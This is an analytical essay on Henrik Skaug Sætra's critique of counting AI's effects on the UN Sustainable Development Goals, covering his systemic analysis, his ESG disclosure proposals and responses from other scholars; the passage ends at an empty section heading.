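# Henrik Skaug Sætra on AI, the Sustainable Development Goals and the system AI belongs to

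## The Sustainable Development Goals and the expert count Sætra challenged

Henrik Skaug Sætra is a Norwegian political scientist who writes about how technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affects politics, society and the environment. His main claim about AI and sustainable development is that nobody can work out AI's effect by looking at one application at a time. A tutoring program or a crop-monitoring system is part of a larger system made up of the firms that own the data and computing power, the markets they sell into, and the laws that do or don't restrain them. Sætra thinks this larger system is unsustainable and that any verdict on AI has to take it into account.

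Sætra said on the podcast Pondering AI, in the episode *AI for Sustainable Development with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, that he had trained in political philosophy, taught environmental ethics and spent a couple of years as a sustainability consultant at the accounting and advisory firm KPMG. He was at Østfold University College in south-eastern Norway when he set out his case in *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2021). The University of Oslo's staff page, *Henrik Skaug Sætra*, now lists him as an associate professor in a group for regenerative technologies.

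The United Nations adopted the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in 2015 and hopes to reach them by 2030. They replaced the eight Millennium Development Goals, which ran from 2000 to 2015, and they cover the economy, society and the environment. There are 17 broad goals, with 169 more specific targets under them.

SDG 13 calls for urgent action on climate change. Its five targets are to make countries more resilient to climate-related disasters (13.1), write climate measures into national policy (13.2), improve education and institutional capacity (13.3), fund action in developing countries (13.a) and build capacity in the least developed and most exposed ones (13.b). None of them sets an amount of emissions to cut, so anyone who scores a technology target by target has no target under which to count tonnes of carbon dioxide.

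### How ten researchers arrived at 134 and 59

Sætra set out to correct a study by a mostly Swedish team, *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), published in Nature Communications. The team went through all 169 targets and concluded that AI could help the world reach 134 of them (79%) and could hinder 59 (35%). These figures add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be in both groups. Target 1.1, on extreme poverty, is one of them. Satellite images and machine learning can show where poor people live, but automation can widen inequality by raising the qualifications that employers demand.

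Vinuesa and colleagues define AI broadly, as any software with at least one of six abilities: perception (face recognition), decision-making (medical diagnosis), prediction (weather forecasts), finding knowledge and patterns in data, interactive communication (chatbots) and logical reasoning. Sætra borrowed this definition and used it again in a later proposal for company reporting, *A Framework for Evaluating and Disclosing the ESG Related Impacts of AI*. But he added the condition that AI has to be a main cause of the effect. Mobile phones, for example, have brought banking to people in developing countries who had none, but they would have done so without AI, so this doesn't count as a benefit of AI. The condition also applies to harms. Those that Vinuesa and colleagues describe include the electricity use of Bitcoin and a forecast that all information and communications technology might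 need up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2030, neither of which is specific to AI.

The team called its method a consensus-based expert elicitation, and the experts were the ten authors. Their fields ranged from fluid mechanics and robotics to freshwater ecology and energy systems. A companion post, *Using the Sustainable Development Goals to understand and guide AI*, explains that they matched topics to expertise and recruited through their own networks. Each goal was assigned to one or more main contributors, who did an initial literature search, and in some cases to additional contributors, who completed the analysis. A reviewer who had not taken part in that work, preferably from a different field, then critiqued the result, and the group debated it until they agreed.

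For each target, the experts looked for published evidence that AI helps or hinders it. One study was enough to record a link, though most targets had several. They accepted research on real applications, laboratory work, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial uses, but rejected media reports and educated guesses.

Sætra likens this to a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts revises its judgements over several rounds until they converge, and he notes that the panel and the authors were the same people. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis represents their own perspective. A draft that Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) circulated under the same title used another definition of AI and arrived at 128 and 58, which gives some idea of how much the counts depend on that perspective. The difference is small, but ten other people might well have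 produced a larger one.

The team also graded its references so that a speculative essay would not count as much as a large field study. Grade A went to work that used sophisticated tools and data on the particular issue and that might generalise. Grade B was for data-based work of narrower reach, C for anecdotal qualitative studies, and D for purely theoretical or speculative work. The grades carried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The team weighted each target by its strongest reference for AI helping and, separately, by its strongest reference for AI hindering. Weighting lowered the share of targets that AI could help from 79% to 71%, and the share it could hinder from 35% to 23%.

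Sætra quotes both kinds of figure for several goals. He calls the unweighted figures "potential" effects and describes the weighted ones as effects with evidence or proof.

| Goal | Could help: potential | Could help: with evidence | Could hinder: potential | Could hinder: with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDG 4, education | 100% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| SDG 8, decent work and growth | 92% | 77% | 33% | 25% |
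| SDG 9, industry, innovation, infrastructure | 100% | 91% | 50% | 34% |
| SDG 10, reduced inequality | 90% | 75% | 70% | 55% |
| SDG 15, life on land | 100% | 88% | 33% | 8% |

These labels can mislead, because every figure in the table rests on published references of some kind. The "with evidence" columns give weighted scores, not the share of targets with proof. SDG 4, for example, has ten targets, so 93% cannot be a share of them. In the last row, SDG 15 has twelve targets, so a potential harm of 33% means four of them, and 8% means a total weight of one. Four links can only add up to one if each has the lowest weight, 0.25, so every harm the team recorded for life on land came from theoretical or speculative work. Sætra reads the 8% as proof of harm for 8% of the targets, but by the team's own grading there was no strong evidence of harm for any of them.

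### Size, double use and the closed experiment

Sætra calls the exercise "a counting game". He objects that a trivial benefit to one target counts as much as a severe threat to another.

Suppose a goal for coastal fishing had ten targets, and moving a target from untouched to fully met took 100 points. AI speeds up permits, tidies catch records, improves weather warnings and so on, moving nine of the targets forward by one point each. The tenth target is to keep the fish stocks alive, but AI helps fleets find the last shoals and sets this target back by 60 points. By a count like the one from 2020, AI helps 90% of the targets and hinders 10%. Adding up the sizes of the effects instead gives nine minus 60, a net loss of 51 points. The 60 is arbitrary, but any harm above nine points would make the total negative.

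One defence of counting is that nobody has a common scale for weighing these effects. To add a gain in girls' schooling to a loss of coral reef, someone must decide what each is worth, and ten academics had no special authority to do that. They avoided the question by counting, but as a result nobody can tell from their totals whether AI does more good than harm.

Grading the evidence makes the invented case worse. Suppose the nine small gains are each supported by a decent data-based study (grade B), while the threat to the fish stocks is supported only by a theoretical argument (grade D). The weighted scores are then 67.5% and 2.5%, so the ratio rises from nine to one to 27 to one, although the effects themselves have not changed. A weight for evidence is at best a rough stand-in for the probability that an effect is real. Comparing gains with harms requires multiplying that probability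 by the size of the effect, and the team recorded nothing about size. Weighting moved the published totals in the same direction, from a little over two to one to about three to one. Vinuesa and colleagues suspect that this is partly because AI research tends to use quantitative methods, which favour the positive findings.

Sætra also objects that the same demonstration can be evidence of both AI's benefits and its harms. He takes an example from the legal scholar Jon Truby, who looked at the models banks use to catch money laundering. Such a model learns which patterns of payment look suspicious. A launderer who can query it, or train a similar one, can try out patterns until one passes. The same work therefore shows that AI can catch launderers and help them get away. Sætra thinks this is true of a great many models. Software that tracks fish stocks for inspectors can also help illegal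 boats find fish and avoid the inspectors, and satellite imagery that helps rangers protect rare animals can help poachers find them.

The rules of evidence made a real difference here. Helpful uses of AI have published studies behind them because people built the systems in order to publish them, while harmful uses go unrecorded unless someone writes them up too. In the study, for example, Vinuesa and colleagues mention that better information about ecosystems might drive people to over-exploit them, but they call this a conjecture and say that nobody has documented such misuse well enough. In their 2019 draft, they had presented the same danger as a finding.

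The double-use point shows only that a launderer could use a model, not that launderers do or that they gain as much as the banks. But most of the 134 benefits are possibilities too. If a demonstration is enough to put a target in the "could help" column, an equally direct inference from it should be enough for the other column. I find it hard to see a principled reason to treat them differently, other than that published studies are easier to count.

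Sætra's remaining objection is about evidence from experiments, which he thinks should be treated with a good deal of scepticism before anyone applies it to a whole country. Researchers running an experiment choose the data, fix the conditions and exclude outside influences. In a society, people change their behaviour, competitors respond, and a tool that worked in one place is used in conditions its makers never tested. Sætra also thinks theory has to fill part of the gap, since nobody can run an experiment on AI's long-term effects on society.

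### What the team had already conceded

Vinuesa and colleagues had already acknowledged Sætra's point about closed experiments. They write that a significant fraction of their favourable studies used laboratory settings, limited datasets or prototypes, and that it is hard to extrapolate from these to real effects. Their examples include a model that predicts rice yields in a semi-arid part of India and another that classifies skin cancers.

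They also concede that self-interest is likely to tilt both researchers and industry towards publishing good news. Harms may take longer studies to discover, and there are few established methods for finding them. Money will tend to go to the most profitable AI projects, which may not be the ones that serve the goals. They add that the wealth from AI may go mainly to people who are already well-off and educated, and their search found only a handful of examples of AI applied to the goals in countries without strong AI research. The companion post, *Using the Sustainable Development Goals to understand and guide AI*, repeats that published research leans towards positive impacts and adds that "we still know little about the topic".

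Sætra therefore goes too far when he writes that the study disregards potential negative impacts. The team also counted published theory, at a quarter of full weight, whereas he suggests it excluded speculative work. His better point is that the team's concessions did not change its numbers. The team acknowledged that the literature favours good news, but did not adjust its finding that AI could help 79% of the targets to account for this.

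In one place, Sætra's figures make the team look more optimistic than it was. He writes that the team has AI helping with every target on poverty (SDG 1) and harming "only 43%" of them. But Vinuesa and colleagues report that weighting the evidence lowered the share of poverty targets at risk by 43 percentage points. If the share had started at 43%, weighting would have reduced it to zero, which is impossible because even the weakest reference keeps a quarter of its weight. The 43% must therefore be the weighted score, and the original share was 86%, or six of the seven targets. Sætra also gives the weighted figure for water and sanitation (SDG 6), which is 28%, while the unweighted share was about 63%. The team had flagged possible harm to most of the targets in both goals, and the weighting made that harm look modest. This rather strengthens Sætra's case against the method, but it weakens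 his charge that its users ignored the dangers.

The paper says that AI "may" act as an enabler. The International Institute for Sustainable Development dropped the "may" in *Event Highlights Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Enabling SDGs*, its summary of a policy event where Ricardo Vinuesa presented the work, and reported that AI benefits 79% of the targets and inhibits 35%. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI and sustainability 2024*, Vinuesa likewise reports that AI seems to bring more positive impacts. That fairly describes what the literature contained, but describing what AI does would require information about the size of the effects, which nobody collected.

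The team does not seem to have published a direct reply to Sætra. Two later papers by its members come closest, though neither is presented as an answer to him, and they point in different directions. Goh and Vinuesa (2021) argue in *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals* that rules should address concrete applications of AI rather than AI technology in general, because such rules are easier to enforce and leave more room for development. Sætra would presumably object that these rules would not affect who owns data and computing power, since that ownership is not an application of AI.

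The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, another of the ten, later took a position closer to Sætra's. In *Good AI for Good*, Theodorou, Nieves and Dignum (2022) repeat the counts of 134 and 59 targets, but they see little hope of AI serving the goals unless someone first deals with bias, energy use, loss of privacy and imbalances of power. They also propose that where people cannot ensure that a system's net effect on society is positive, the most sustainable choice is not to build or deploy it. Applying this rule to a real system would require weighing its harms against its benefits, and a count of targets doesn't help with that.

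## Sætra's theoretical analysis of AI within its economic and political system

Sætra's 2021 paper is a theoretical argument about how AI's effects spread through an economy, and it doesn't measure AI's harms and benefits either. It begins with what AI requires.

Recent progress in AI has depended on ever larger datasets and the computing power to process them. A handful of companies and countries control both. Sætra mentions Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, with Alibaba and Tencent trying to catch up. When people elsewhere use AI, most of the profit goes back to the companies' home countries. The companies also have good reason to build for the customers who can pay most. For example, a firm that makes tutoring software may concentrate on its home market, and pupils there will get further ahead of pupils whose languages the software doesn't cover.

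These companies belong to an economic system that depends on growth, and Sætra holds that this system has produced extreme inequality and environmental damage along with wealth. Engineers use AI to plan wind farms but also to extract oil and gas more efficiently, and manufacturers use it to create demand for new products. An application can therefore do some good where people use it and still add to a larger harm elsewhere, which a study of only the place of use would miss.

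Sætra takes the term for this mistake, isolationist analysis, from the organisational theorist Stephen Barley's book *Work and Technological Change* (2020). In *Technology and Sustainable Development* (2023), a volume he edited, Sætra explains that Barley distinguishes two kinds of technological change. Substitutional change means that a technology does an existing job a little better, while infrastructural change also alters institutions, jobs and the distribution of power. A robot that helps nurses lift patients mostly substitutes for muscle, but robots that replaced carers altogether would change what a care home is and when old people move into one. Sætra thinks purely substitutional change is rare.

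### Direct effects, levels and five groups of goals

To trace the wider consequences, Sætra first separates direct from indirect effects. A direct effect is one AI has on a goal directly, such as the emissions from training a large model (SDG 13). An indirect effect reaches a goal through another goal, as when AI speeds up research (SDG 9) that leads to a better way of cleaning water (SDG 6). A goal has ripple effects if progress on it changes the prospects of other goals. Better schooling, for instance, would also help with gender equality, jobs and the quality of institutions.

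He also separates three levels of effect. Micro effects fall on individuals, meso effects on groups, companies, sectors or regions, and macro effects on whole societies and the relations between countries. AI might make one country richer (meso) while widening the gap between that country and others (macro) and the gaps among its citizens (micro). The levels are defined slightly differently across his work. In 2021 Sætra put a single country's growth at the meso level, but in the 2023 volume the macro level can be national, regional or global. Macro effects can also be good. In health, he contrasts benefits at the macro and meso levels with possible harms to individuals and groups.

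Sætra then sorts the goals into five groups according to how much AI matters to each goal, whether AI affects it mainly directly, and whether the goal has important ripple effects.

| Group | Goals | How AI affects them, in Sætra's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SDG 8 (decent work and growth), SDG 9 (industry, innovation, infrastructure) | High impact, good and bad, with large ripple effects |
| 2 | SDG 3 (health), SDG 4 (education), SDG 11 (cities), SDG 16 (peace, justice, institutions) | Direct effects, with ripple effects |
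| 3 | SDG 5 (gender equality), SDG 10 (reduced inequality), SDG 13 (climate) | Varied direct effects, with limited ripple effects |
| 4 | SDG 1 (poverty), SDG 2 (hunger), SDG 12 (consumption and production) | High impact, but mainly indirect, with limited ripple effects |
| 5 | SDG 6 (water), SDG 7 (energy), SDG 14 (oceans), SDG 15 (life on land), SDG 17 (partnerships) | Minor direct effects or none, and limited indirect ones |

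Goals in the last row may matter a great deal to the world; Sætra just thinks AI has little to do with reaching them.

### From growth to poverty and inequality

Sætra's approach is clearest in his argument about growth. He regards it as proven that AI raises output (SDG 8). Growth could then lift people out of poverty (SDG 1), and it would also reduce inequality (SDG 10) if the poor gained faster than the rich. Sætra thinks nearly all of AI's effect on poverty comes through growth. But the goal of SDG 8 is sustained, inclusive and sustainable growth, with at least 7% a year in the least developed countries, and he sees little evidence that AI brings growth of that kind. He cites the economist Lucas Chancel on the unprecedented share of wealth that the richest now hold. He adds that start-ups in developing countries usually end up with Western owners, which some critics call a new colonialism.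 He concludes that AI probably makes inequality worse. Since poverty is partly relative, he says, growth with rising inequality will leave more people in relative poverty.

That last step doesn't always follow. Statisticians usually call a household relatively poor if its income is below some fraction of the median, such as 60%. If five households have incomes of 10, 14, 20, 30 and 50, the median is 20, the poverty line is 12, and one household is poor. If AI then doubles the richest household's income to 100, the economy grows by 40% and inequality rises, but the median doesn't move and there is still only one poor household. If AI instead raises the top three incomes by a quarter, the median becomes 25, the line rises to 15, and two households are poor although nobody has lost any money.

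Relative poverty therefore rises when middle incomes grow faster than the lowest incomes. Huge gains for a few owners, the pattern Sætra has in mind, need not increase it. Both patterns widen inequality and would miss target 10.1, which is for the incomes of the poorest 40% to grow faster than the national average. So his argument is stronger for SDG 10 than for SDG 1.

Sætra's argument also has a gap at its first step, from AI to rising inequality. He notes that inequality rose as the technology giants grew, but taxes, wages and house prices changed then too, and he doesn't try to separate AI's part. As he says, theory may have to fill that gap, but it better supports the claim that AI may be widening inequality than the claim that it probably is.

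Even so, the chain reveals a problem with the 2020 count, in which AI could help with 11 of the 12 targets under SDG 8, all seven under SDG 1 and nine of the ten under SDG 10. These make up 27 of the 134 favourable links. To the extent that the gains on poverty and inequality would simply result from growth, the count credits AI with the same growth three times. If that growth is the wrong kind, all of those links fail.

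Innovation raises the same problem on a larger scale. Sætra calls innovation AI's most important contribution "bar none", because new knowledge helps with almost every other goal. He would count that contribution once, under SDG 9, and not again under other goals such as water and energy.

A count of targets isn't wrong merely because one cause moves several of them, since growth that feeds people does serve two goals. The count misleads only when readers take the total for the number of separate benefits of AI. Some of the links also don't depend on growth, such as the satellite maps that show where poor people live.

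Sætra's own conclusion is open to a similar complaint. He writes that AI, seen in context, is tied to severe threats to most of the SDGs, but much of his case depends on one mechanism, unequal access to AI. He raises it when discussing hunger, health, education, water, infrastructure and partnerships, as well as inequality itself. If AI's benefits to innovation should count only once, then unequal access should also count only once.

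### AI on the farm

Sætra's analysis of farming (SDG 2) shows how AI's effects can differ by level. Farmers who can afford AI use it to drive machinery, monitor fields and animals, and develop new crops. Their farms become more productive, which is a gain at the meso level, but farmers in poor countries can't afford the same equipment and fall further behind, which is a loss at the macro level.

He compares this with the arrival of snowmobiles among the Skolt reindeer herders of Lapland. The herders wanted a quicker way to gather their animals, but the machines changed how the community divided its wealth and work.

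Higher yields might not reduce hunger either. Breeders can use AI to develop crops that are tasty and profitable but not very nutritious. Rich countries have long produced more food than they need without the surplus reaching the hungry, and Sætra sees no reason why AI would change that.

Sætra leaves out prices, which could matter a lot. If AI lowers the world price of grain, poor families who buy their food gain, while poor farmers who sell theirs lose. Both are macro effects. Sorting effects by level draws attention to them, but finding out which is larger requires data on prices and incomes.

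A writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, raises a related worry about wildlife conservation. Researchers may take data from lower-income countries to train models in North America and Europe, and the lower-income countries may then receive AI-driven instructions about how to use their own land. The writer credits Sætra and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe with the general approach.

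### Televisions, inequality and partnerships

Sætra's argument depends heavily on the economic and political system AI belongs to, yet he leaves that system's exact details outside the paper's scope. He mentions surveillance capitalism, the data economy and platform capitalism as names that other writers use, but these are different diagnoses. Privacy law is probably the remedy if the problem is that companies profit from personal data, while competition law looks more useful if a few platforms control access to markets. An economy that can't stop growing would need something more drastic than either. Until someone specifies the problem, it's hard to tell how much of the harm AI causes and how much the same economy would cause without it.

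Sætra could reply that he doesn't need a full theory of capitalism to show that published verdicts on AI are too favourable, only the premise that a few firms own the key resources and seek profit. This seems right, but the paper's subtitle makes a stronger claim by referring to "the Unsustainability of the Sociotechnical System", and he supports that claim with little more than a few citations on inequality and emissions.

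Sætra's condition that AI must be a main cause creates another difficulty. Besides mobile banking, he uses it to reject many features of smart cities and technology that empowers women, because these work without AI. Under SDG 12, however, he counts smart televisions among AI's harms, because their makers tell customers that old sets won't run new apps and must be replaced. A television without AI can become obsolete in the same way if its maker stops updating the software.

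The best reply is that AI gives companies a reason to connect televisions, since they can analyse what people watch and use that to sell advertising. That may be true, but a bank might say the same about mobile phones, whose data it can use to decide who gets a loan. If such a loose connection is enough to attribute harms to AI, it should be enough to attribute benefits to it too. Sætra could have left out the televisions with little loss to his argument, because other harms on his list easily pass the stricter test, including the emissions from training models and the use of facial recognition to control a population.

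Sætra's grouping of the goals rests on one person's judgement, whereas the 2020 study drew on ten people's. He gives no thresholds for "high" or "limited" impact, and his two placements of SDG 10 don't fit his own text. He puts it among the goals that AI affects directly, but in his discussion the benefits would come through inclusive growth and the harms through growth that isn't inclusive, so both effects are indirect. He also gives SDG 10 limited ripple effects, though he says in his account of poverty that rising inequality increases relative poverty.

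Sætra puts SDG 17 in the group on which AI has little or no effect, but also writes that control of AI by a few powerful nations is "a key inhibitor of the SDGs in general" and should greatly concern anyone working on SDG 17. One can reconcile these claims by saying that AI applications do little for partnerships, while partnerships need to change who owns AI, but Sætra's main point is that analysts shouldn't separate the applications from the system that owns them.

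Sætra calls the framework tentative, invites others to improve it, and acknowledges that AI affects every goal both directly and indirectly to some degree. He explains his reasons for each goal, so a reader can move SDG 10 to another group without affecting the rest. He reports no total that such a move would change, unlike the 2020 study, where moving a target would change the headline figure.

### What the goals themselves leave out

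Sætra concedes that even a perfect SDG analysis would miss some of AI's effects on people. The goals deal mostly with distribution. They give critics grounds to object to facial recognition that works badly for black women, but little basis for objecting to surveillance that works equally well on everyone. Loss of privacy counts only when it leads to unfair treatment, and loss of autonomy to automated decisions has no clear place. He recommends using human rights, moral philosophy and law to address these issues.

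He also thinks the goals rely too much on technology. Many call for more of it, even where technology helped cause the problem. This criticism took up one paragraph in 2021 and became a central theme of his later work.

His book *AI for the Sustainable Development Goals* came out in 2022. Its second chapter, *AI and the SDGs in Context*, traces the modern idea of sustainable development to 1987, when a UN commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland defined it as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. In the 2023 volume, Sætra cites the book for the view that the SDGs need other frameworks beside them and for the conclusion that technology is weakest at bringing about political change.

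The 2023 volume is about techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as solvable by technology. Sætra notes that the Brundtland commission wanted technology to drive a new era of economic growth, and that this hope carried over into the SDGs. In 2021 he had mostly complained that AI's growth wasn't inclusive, but here he asks whether societies should pursue growth at all. He draws on the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, who held that nature has value apart from its usefulness to people. Næss preferred "soft" technology, which local communities can understand, repair and control, to "hard" technology, which makes them dependent on distant experts and brings in foreign values and institutions.

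By these criteria, an AI model in a foreign company's data centre is among the hardest technologies, and so is a modern vaccine. Yet Sætra says that vaccines worked very well against COVID-19 while AI and big data achieved little, so softness is evidently not the only thing that matters. He seems to accept this, since he doesn't want to abolish technology and doubts that anyone could end growth at once without badly hurting the poorest people. He wants stronger political control over which technologies societies adopt, and he believes technology won't deliver most of the SDGs without such control.

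### Lock-in and the case against sustainable AI

Political control of a technology gets harder over time because people come to depend on it. This is the central argument of Robbins and van Wynsberghe's *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2022). They think AI is becoming infrastructure that, like the power grid, people build other services on and notice only when it fails. The article also appears in *Towards the Sustainability of AI* (2023), a collection that van Wynsberghe, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues edited.

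They compare reliance on AI to carbon lock-in. A coal plant is expensive to build and cheap to run, so once it exists there are strong economic and political reasons to keep it open. They fear that hospitals, schools, banks and governments will come to rely on AI in the same way before anyone has assessed its environmental impact, from mining to electronic waste. Even attempts to make AI more ethical can add to that impact, because some methods for explaining a model's decisions require training another model.

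This explains why the system would be hard to leave once people saw its faults, which Sætra's 2021 paper doesn't do. It's less clear that AI is what locks people in. Robbins and van Wynsberghe mention businesses in Ghana that couldn't function during Facebook's 2021 outage, and argue that without AI there would be no Facebook. But those businesses depended on having their customers on one company's platform, and they would have been just as stuck if Facebook had shown posts in date order. A coal plant also has to burn coal while it runs, whereas a data centre can change its electricity supply. Robbins and van Wynsberghe dismiss technology companies' appeals to renewable energy as frivolous, because even renewable energy is precious in a climate emergency. That is a good reason to use less of it, but it doesn't make lock-in to AI like lock-in to coal.

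Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, apply the idea to ownership, where it fits Sætra's case better. They argue that the industry's choice to pursue ever larger scale locked in a future where a handful of firms control the market. In an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *Stuck in an Unsustainable Infrastructure* (2022), van Wynsberghe called regulation the only way to hold those firms accountable for AI's hidden costs. Like Sætra, she thinks politics could still change the outcome.

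Paul Schütze of Osnabrück University argues in *The Problem of Sustainable AI* (2024) that the whole idea of sustainable AI serves the economic interests that created the climate crisis. He distinguishes AI as a set of tools, AI as a network of data, labour, minerals and companies, and AI as an ideology, the belief that a superior machine intelligence will solve problems that politics has failed to solve. Sætra's sociotechnical system corresponds roughly to the network. Schütze thinks people who understand the network still hope for ethical, low-carbon AI because they hold the ideology. He cites Sætra's introduction to the 2023 volume in a remark about people who see AI for sustainability as a purely technological endeavour. If Schütze means that Sætra is one of them, he has misread the introduction, which warns against studying technologies in isolation.

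Schütze grants that AI may provide good climate solutions, such as in water management and energy networks. He says the social and environmental harms are considerable but doesn't weigh them against the benefits, so his case against sustainable AI depends mainly on where the idea came from. But a self-interested company can sell a system that cuts emissions. Sætra's position is easier to defend here because he allows that AI might do a lot of good under different ownership and rules.

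Schütze's own analogy illustrates the difficulty. Engineers reversed the Chicago River to serve the region's industry, which opened a route for invasive carp to reach the Great Lakes. Others later put an electric barrier in the river to stop the fish. Schütze compares sustainable AI to the barrier because both use more control to fix the results of earlier control. But he also reports that the barrier has worked so far, and switching it off while the river still runs backwards would let the carp through.

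## What company reports reveal about AI's effects

To apply Sætra's theory to a company, an analyst needs to know what the company does with AI, and the company holds most of that information. *A Framework for Evaluating and Disclosing the ESG Related Impacts of AI*, which Sætra published in July 2021 and which also appears in the collection by van Wynsberghe and colleagues, proposes a way to disclose it. The paper adapts his theory to the reports in which large companies describe their environmental, social and governance (ESG) effects and risks.

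Companies can choose from many frameworks for these reports. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes the most widely used standards, while the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) writes its standards for investors. Sætra complains that a company can satisfy all the frameworks without examining what its AI does. He quotes a SASB judgement that business ethics was unlikely to be material, or something investors need to know about, for technology and communications companies. SASB did list customer privacy, data security and energy use as likely to be material for them, but Sætra thinks these categories are too broad to cover AI's less obvious effects.

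Sætra wants companies to first ask how their AI helps and harms the SDGs, and only then translate the answers into GRI or SASB terms. If a company starts from a list of indicators instead, it collects only the data they call for.

### One table for each goal

The company fills in a table for each goal, with gains on the left, harms on the right and a short summary of the total effect in the middle. Each side has separate entries for micro, meso and macro effects. "Ripples to" lists the other goals that these effects influence, and "ripples from" lists the goals through which the company's AI indirectly affects this one. Sætra uses guide questions from research on AI ethics to prompt the company's answers.

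Consider office software that helps staff get more done and also lets managers monitor them. Using Sætra's sample questions and his remarks about Microsoft's office software, a company might fill in the table for SDG 8 (decent work and growth) like this:

| | Gains | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Staff finish routine work faster | Managers watch staff more closely |
| Meso | The employer's output and profits rise | Some groups of workers miss out on the growth |
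| Macro | The economy grows | Running the software causes emissions |
| Ripples to | SDG 1 (poverty), SDG 3 (health), SDG 9 (innovation) | SDG 3 (health), SDG 5 (gender equality), SDG 10 (inequality), SDG 13 (climate), SDG 15 (life on land) |

Sætra's sample lists SDG 4 (education) and SDG 9 under "ripples from". Health appears on both sides of the table, because growth can pay for better care but constant monitoring can make people ill.

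The table clearly shows that the employer's gain comes with a loss for the staff. But it has no place for the size of an effect, which Sætra also found missing from the 2020 count. Suppose the software saves each employee 20 minutes a day and also records every message they send. To sum this up in the middle of the table, someone at the company has to decide how much privacy 20 minutes is worth.

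Filling in 17 tables would take a lot of work, so Sætra lets companies shorten the list of goals. A company first interviews people inside and outside the firm, reviews its own strengths and weaknesses, and reads the research on AI's effects. It then uses a materiality analysis to look for the goals that its stakeholders care about most, that it affects most directly, and that it can do something about.

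This step could undo part of the theory. Sætra had argued that AI affects poverty, hunger and consumption mainly through other goals, so a company that keeps only the goals it affects most directly would probably drop all three. They might still be listed under "ripples to" in another table, but with no account of who gains or loses. Stakeholders may not raise them either, because people rarely ask about effects they haven't heard of.

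### Microsoft's success stories

Sætra read Microsoft's corporate responsibility reports for 2018 and 2019 and its separate report on the SDGs to show what the method might improve. He picked Microsoft because it was one of the larger companies in the sector and he already knew its reporting. He says he looked at comparable companies to make sure that Microsoft was neither unusually good nor unusually bad. He wanted to know how far the company discussed AI as a matter of social responsibility, and whether and how it used the SDGs.

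Sætra found mostly success stories in Microsoft's reports. Customers had used the company's AI to save energy in the United Arab Emirates, reduce a hotel chain's environmental footprint and study Arctic glaciers. Microsoft wrote that AI was part of nearly all its major products. Sætra saw this as an opportunity for a broad account of their effects, but Microsoft gave few specifics about harm. In 2018 it said it was investing in tools to detect bias, but didn't describe its progress or plans. It also acknowledged that AI raised hard questions about jobs, privacy and fairness, and referred readers to a book it had published. In 2019 it added six ethical principles with brief explanations, and put the SDG symbols on the chapter title pages.

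Microsoft said in the SDG report that it was describing its contribution to the goals, not its overall effect on them. It described using AI to detect deepfakes but did not mention that people also use AI to make them. Sætra would also have considered the glacier research alongside the emissions from running AI, which help to melt glaciers.

Microsoft said that it followed the GRI standards, and its website listed awards and recognition from 13 sources. This one example is enough to show that a company can meet the usual expectations while disclosing little about the harm its AI may do. It can't show that the undisclosed harms are large. For instance, Microsoft's silence about surveillance is no evidence that employers use its software to spy on staff.

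It's also hard to say how typical Microsoft was. In the paper, Sætra doesn't give his findings for the other companies or describe a scoring scheme that others could use to repeat the exercise. On Pondering AI in February 2023, he said Google's reports had the same faults, with numbers that revealed little about AI and boastful text. All three Microsoft reports are older than ChatGPT, so they can't show what AI companies disclose now.

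### Making companies disclose

Sætra developed the proposal further in *The AI ESG protocol* (2022). He describes the protocol as a flexible, high-level tool for evaluating and disclosing the ESG effects of a company's AI and data. It covers the company's capabilities and assets as well as its activities.

In the February 2023 interview, he said that the protocol has three tiers. The first applies to every company and includes topics such as greenhouse gas emissions and board diversity. The second and third cover the company's sector and its particular activities in more detail. A bank, for example, might report its total emissions in the first tier, its use of AI in lending in the second, and its tests of a particular credit model in the third.

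Sætra would have the report include both figures and brief answers to fixed questions, such as how a company governs its AI and where readers can find out more. Investors who compare many companies want figures and rankings, but figures can't easily show who is responsible for a model or what happens when it fails. Fixed questions would also make it harder for companies to fill the space with good news.

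Sætra doesn't expect companies to volunteer bad news, or to act as "social agents" at all. He sees them as like Adam Smith's baker, who feeds people to make money. He wants regulation to prevent the worst behaviour and reward the best, and he wants disclosure rules because shareholders can't punish a company for harm they don't know about. In the 2021 paper, he also argued that companies with poor records would find it harder to raise capital and attract good staff. He thought even companies that ignored his framework would be affected, because regulators would learn what AI does from other companies' reports.

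In December 2023, in Pondering AI's *Environmental & Social Sustainability w/ Henrik Skaug Saetra*, Sætra called for a legal duty to publish the environmental effects of training and running AI systems. He said that estimates for ChatGPT varied wildly, even though it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and Microsoft prided itself on giving Azure customers such figures. He also thought a legal duty would speed up work on life-cycle assessment for AI, which covers its environmental effects from raw materials through use to disposal.

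In the same interview he said he preferred simple, technology-neutral regulation to rules written in response to each new invention. A duty to report specifically on AI doesn't fit that preference very well, though it would apply to every kind of AI and wouldn't need rewriting for each new model.

Sætra admits that companies could use his framework for greenwashing. The voluntary version does little to prevent this, since the company chooses the goals, answers the questions, writes the summary and doesn't have to publish the table. He also recommends the exercise to companies partly because they often discover good work they hadn't been publicising. A law could require publication, and outside auditors could catch false figures.

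Neither would help much with society-wide effects, which a single company may be unable to see. Imagine that 50 software firms each sell a tool that eliminates 1% of a country's clerical jobs. Each firm could honestly call its effect minor, but together they would have eliminated half the jobs. Adding up company reports can also overstate gains. If Microsoft's software cuts a hotel chain's energy use, both companies can report the saving, so it would be counted twice.

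Companies also have little reason to regard some of these effects as harms. Sætra suggests that workplace software could increase inequality if one company owns it and keeps it proprietary. To report this effect, the company would have to list its market position as a harm in its sustainability report while presenting it to shareholders as a strength. Researchers and regulators can judge such effects better, but they need comparable figures from many companies.

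### What investors learned from 28 companies

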